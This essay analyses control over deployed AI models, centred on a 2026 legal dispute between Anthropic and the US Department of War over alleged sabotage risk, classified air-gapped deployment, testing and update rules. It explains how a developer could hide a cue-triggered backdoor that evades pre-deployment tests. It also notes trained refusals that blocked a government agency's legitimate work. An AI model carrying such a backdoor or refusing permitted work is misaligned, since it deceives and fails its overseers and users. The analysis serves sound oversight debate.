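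The case for regulating AI developers through cloud providers rests partly on information the providers already have. From billing records and technical measurements, a provider can often tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and estimate how much computation it has used, without reading the customer's data. A regulator that receives this information can use it to check a developer's claims. The provider can also cut off a developer that ignores an order.

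In the June withdrawal, AWS removed two models from every region on a Friday evening, which supports the argument that hosts can act quickly. AWS also has more control on Bedrock than Heim and colleagues assume a host has over ordinary rented machines, because it runs the model itself and can stop it without disturbing the customer's other work. If Anthropic had defied the order, the government could have turned to a few cloud companies to remove Fable 5 from most of the places where businesses bought it. Anthropic's own service would have been harder to shut down this way, though it too depends on rented computing power.

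But AWS carried out a decision that the developer had already accepted. A host deciding for itself would need evidence about the danger, and billing records would not have shown whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious. Anthropic and the government disagreed about that even after both had seen the findings. Hosts are also poor judges of disputes in which they have a stake, and Amazon had several stakes in this one.

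Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that closer monitoring threatens customers' privacy and trade secrets, and that a customer can divide its work among several providers or move it to a country with weaker rules. They therefore consider international cooperation essential. The reaction to the June order suggests that cooperation will be hard to achieve. Nolan reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. If hosts enforce one government's rules, customers elsewhere have more reason to look for a host outside its reach, and each customer that leaves weakens the enforcement.

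Legislation could improve much of this. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both proposals mostly leave out the hosts. A law could also require hosts to carry out a valid order within a set time, protect them from customers' claims when they do, and let a developer challenge an order before a host acts on it, except in an emergency.

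## What control is left once the model runs in a sealed government cloud?

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it asked AWS to stop serving the model, and AWS did. Anthropic would have to ask the US government to stop running a model on a classified military network, and the government could refuse. Anthropic's staff cannot log in to those machines, see what the military asks Claude or install a new version themselves. But Anthropic still trains every version the military receives, so it can shape Claude's behavior before delivery.

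Both facts became central to a legal dispute in 2026. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws and argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during military operations. A federal judge in California rejected one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

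### How a classified deployment works

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic trains these models to handle classified material that the commercial Claude might refuse.

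AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* describes the military systems as "air-gapped" and says that a contractor manages them. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so a developer cannot send it commands remotely. On ordinary Bedrock, the machines serve customers over the internet, and AWS uses access rules to keep Anthropic out.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a new version of the model reaches the military. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Department or its main contractor. The cloud provider and the Department then test its security and evaluate it independently. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of a baseline model and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these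 tests and can only respond to the Department's feedback. No user gets the new version until it has passed this review, so an update needs the cooperation of both the cloud provider and the government.

Anthropic's commercial classifiers can block a request, but Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and logs the score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy still applies as a contract, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot see directly whether the military complies.

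### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

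Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Department would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label on social media. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and the Department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

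Congress wrote the two laws behind the label to stop sabotage. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers sabotage, malicious functions and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Congress had foreign companies in mind when it passed the 2018 law, including Kaspersky, a Russian software maker whose products could have given the Russian government access to American systems.

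### The government's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The Department would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Michael also cited Anthropic's conduct. In a later declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's two restrictions. He also reported that, in a conversation with a contractor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In court, the government argued that the Department "is not required to tolerate the risk" to critical systems at pivotal moments,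 according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

The government's reasoning does not depend on proof that Anthropic sabotaged anything. A military that relies on a model it cannot fully inspect has to predict how the supplier will behave in a crisis, and a supplier that objects to some lawful uses may seem riskier than one that does not. Thayer (2026) made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer criticised the California court for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

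Anthropic answered the factual claims through Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who had earlier overseen AI deployments for government customers at AWS. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" Ramasamy said in March. Anthropic repeated this in the April brief and added that nobody at the company could log in to a Department system to change or disable a running model. The table compares the main allegations with Anthropic's answers.

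| The Department's allegation | Anthropic's answer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | It has no access and no kill switch | Claude may refuse a task because of its training |
| Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation | It cannot push changes to a deployed model | A cleared engineer could make changes, if the Department granted access |
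| Claude could drift as Anthropic adds data | A deployed model is static | The next version may behave differently |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Department and the cloud provider test each model | The tests may not trigger the hidden behavior |
| Anthropic wants to approve operations | It offered contract language giving up any veto | The parties may still disagree over what the contract forbids |

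Anthropic has the better evidence on live access. The California court found that the government had not rebutted Ramasamy's account and had backed away from its claim of a backdoor. Nothing in the official record described how a backdoor might work. In the appeal, however, Michael submitted a newer declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. One was through cleared Anthropic engineers, who may work on a deployed model. Anthropic replied that only the Department could give them access and that they would work under its supervision. Those controls would make secret interference harder, though a supervisor may not understand all of a specialist's work.

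The two accounts of the December meeting may also be compatible. Anthropic could have meant the phone call as a concession, a way for the Department to get an exception to a fixed rule, while an official planning an operation would see the same offer as a requirement to ask permission. Amodei had told the Department before the label that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the questioned operation.

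### Two courts, two results

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic's conduct did not make it a supply-chain risk under the 2010 law, because that law concerns covert acts and Anthropic had stated its position openly.

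Lin relied partly on the government's behavior. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which would be odd if they believed that the company poisoned its software. Hegseth had also allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. This is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a department may need time to replace a product even if it considers the risk unacceptable in the long run.

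The government's explanation changed as well. In March it told the court that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted its contract term. It later said it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. Signing the contract would do little to prevent that, and Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have signed without complaint.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the 2018 law's label. In April it refused to suspend the label but asked the parties to explain how Claude operates once the Department deploys it. At the May hearing, the judges focused on the model's opacity. Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the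 model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Department "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law. As summarised in Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

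The California and Washington judgments concern different laws, so the Department's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law stands despite the California judgment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

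The judges disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin accepted that Claude is a black box, but found it no riskier than any other company's model. Katsas and Rao appeared to treat that opacity as a risk in itself. It is harder to decide whether the government may exclude one developer for a risk that every developer's model carries. Lin concluded that only Anthropic's public stance set it apart, and that this could not justify the label.

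### Influence before delivery

Anthropic states in its brief that it can influence Claude's military use "only prior to operational deployment". That exception is significant because developers shape most of a model's behavior before deployment. Anthropic also claims that it has no "means" or "opportunity" to introduce vulnerabilities, but its evidence covers only models already in service. It builds every replacement model, and could introduce a vulnerability while doing so.

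Some of the developer's influence is open, such as trained refusals, which remain in the weights when the model moves into a sealed network. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. The agency could not get some of its work done until Anthropic helped, even though nobody had interfered with the model or acted maliciously. A military unit could face the same problem in the middle of an operation, even if Anthropic had no kill switch, and Anthropic might not know it had happened.

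Hidden influence is harder to rule out. In principle, a developer could train a model to work normally until a particular cue appears in a prompt, and then give subtly wrong answers. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this to Claude Gov. Lin acknowledged that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but saw this as a reason not to single out Anthropic.

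Pre-deployment testing is good at finding accidental faults that occur fairly often, but poor at finding a fault that someone has designed to stay hidden. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 ordinary requests, and the Department runs 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. But if the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain place name, tests that don't include that name will miss the fault, however many the Department runs.

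Network isolation makes sabotage harder to target. Anthropic cannot see military prompts, so it would have to guess which words a future operation would use. A broad cue, such as the name of a likely enemy, would be easier to guess, but the Department's testers would probably include it in their tests too.

Comparing a new version with the old one helps testers only a little, because legitimate improvements also change the answers and not every difference is a sign of tampering. A deployed model does not change by itself, so the Department can keep using a version it trusts while it examines the next one for as long as it likes. Until it switches, it has to live with the old version's faults.

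### Correction and sabotage by the same route

A correction to Claude's weights arrives as a complete new model rather than a small patch. A sabotaged model would arrive in the same form, and the recipient could not tell the two apart by reading the weights. A developer that can install a correction without delay can therefore also install something harmful. Similarly, if it has the access to stop a dangerous model, it can also stop a useful one during a battle.

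#### The case for developer access

Suppose intelligence analysts use Claude to translate intercepted messages, and Anthropic learns from its commercial customers that this version sometimes drops the word "not". Without access to the classified system, Anthropic's engineers can't check whether the analysts were affected or begin a repair there. They can only warn the Department, which has to find the bad translations itself and test a replacement while the analysts keep working.

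The developer also usually knows the model best. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the Department's operational expertise. Access would also let the developer notice forbidden uses. On a sealed network, a ban on mass surveillance depends largely on the honesty of the organisation it restricts.

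This argument weakens once lives depend on the system's availability. Even a well-meant change can break something at the wrong moment, as Anthropic's routine load-balancing change did in August 2025. The Department would have to trust Anthropic's security as well as its intentions, because foreign spies would target a developer's login and could use it for their own ends if they stole it.

#### The case for government or host approval

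The military is responsible for what happens when it uses a model, so it has a strong claim to decide which model it uses. A commander can plan around a known weakness more easily than around an unexpected change. Government approval also helps protect against a disloyal supplier, and against mistakes or intruders at the developer, because the government tests the model before the military uses it. Requiring the host's approval as well adds a second group of testers who know the serving software.

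Reviewers can be slow to approve a new version, and they may not understand the fault it is meant to fix. The government may also have its own reasons to reject a correction. If Anthropic found that Claude misidentified civilians and retrained it to refuse certain targeting tasks, the Department could decline the new version and keep using the old one. In blocking the developer's veto, the approval process would also have blocked a safety measure.

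#### The case for requiring both to agree

Under a two-party rule, a new version of the model would enter service only if both the developer and the government approved it. The present arrangement comes close, because Anthropic alone trains new versions of Claude and the Department alone can accept them. A stricter rule could require digital signatures, so that the machines rejected any weights not signed by both parties. That would also stop the host or the government from quietly retraining the model and presenting it as the developer's work.

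Either party could then block an urgent repair. A signature also shows only that someone agreed to a change, which could still be harmful. The parties could reduce delays by setting a time limit for reviewing emergency corrections and keeping a tested older version ready. They would also need a way to share information about faults, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the risk scores and can hardly correct a problem that the Department does not report.

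Stopping a model needs a different rule from changing one. If the government and the developer both had to agree before switching off a faulty model, the military could have to keep using it. The government alone should therefore be able to stop the model or return to an older version. Giving the developer the same power would recreate the kill switch the Department feared.

For a classified network, requiring both the developer and the government to approve changes, while letting the government alone halt the model, seems better than giving either party sole control. The developer would have a part in every correction but no control over operations. It could not technically enforce limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and would have to rely on contracts, courts and Congress for that. Anthropic already accepts much of this. Its brief proposed narrower measures that the Department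 could have used instead of the label, including acceptance criteria for models and operational controls for particular uses.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and said it would keep its own safeguards in place. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei had just lost the Department's business and was writing about a rival, so the remark is weak evidence about how the safeguards work.

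In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. In February, he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. OpenAI's agreement presumably includes the "any lawful use" language, so the Department could argue that OpenAI had broken its contract if one of the company's safeguards blocked a lawful request.

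How much control OpenAI keeps depends mainly on who can change the safeguards after delivery. If OpenAI can update classifiers on a live military system or use them to block requests, it has the kind of power the Department accused Anthropic of wanting. Officials might accept this because they trust OpenAI more, but the technical risk would be the same. If OpenAI needs the Department's permission for each change, its position is close to Anthropic's, except that its filters might be able to block requests, while Claude Gov's monitor can only record them. OpenAI's assurance that its safeguards remain in place could be true under either arrangement.
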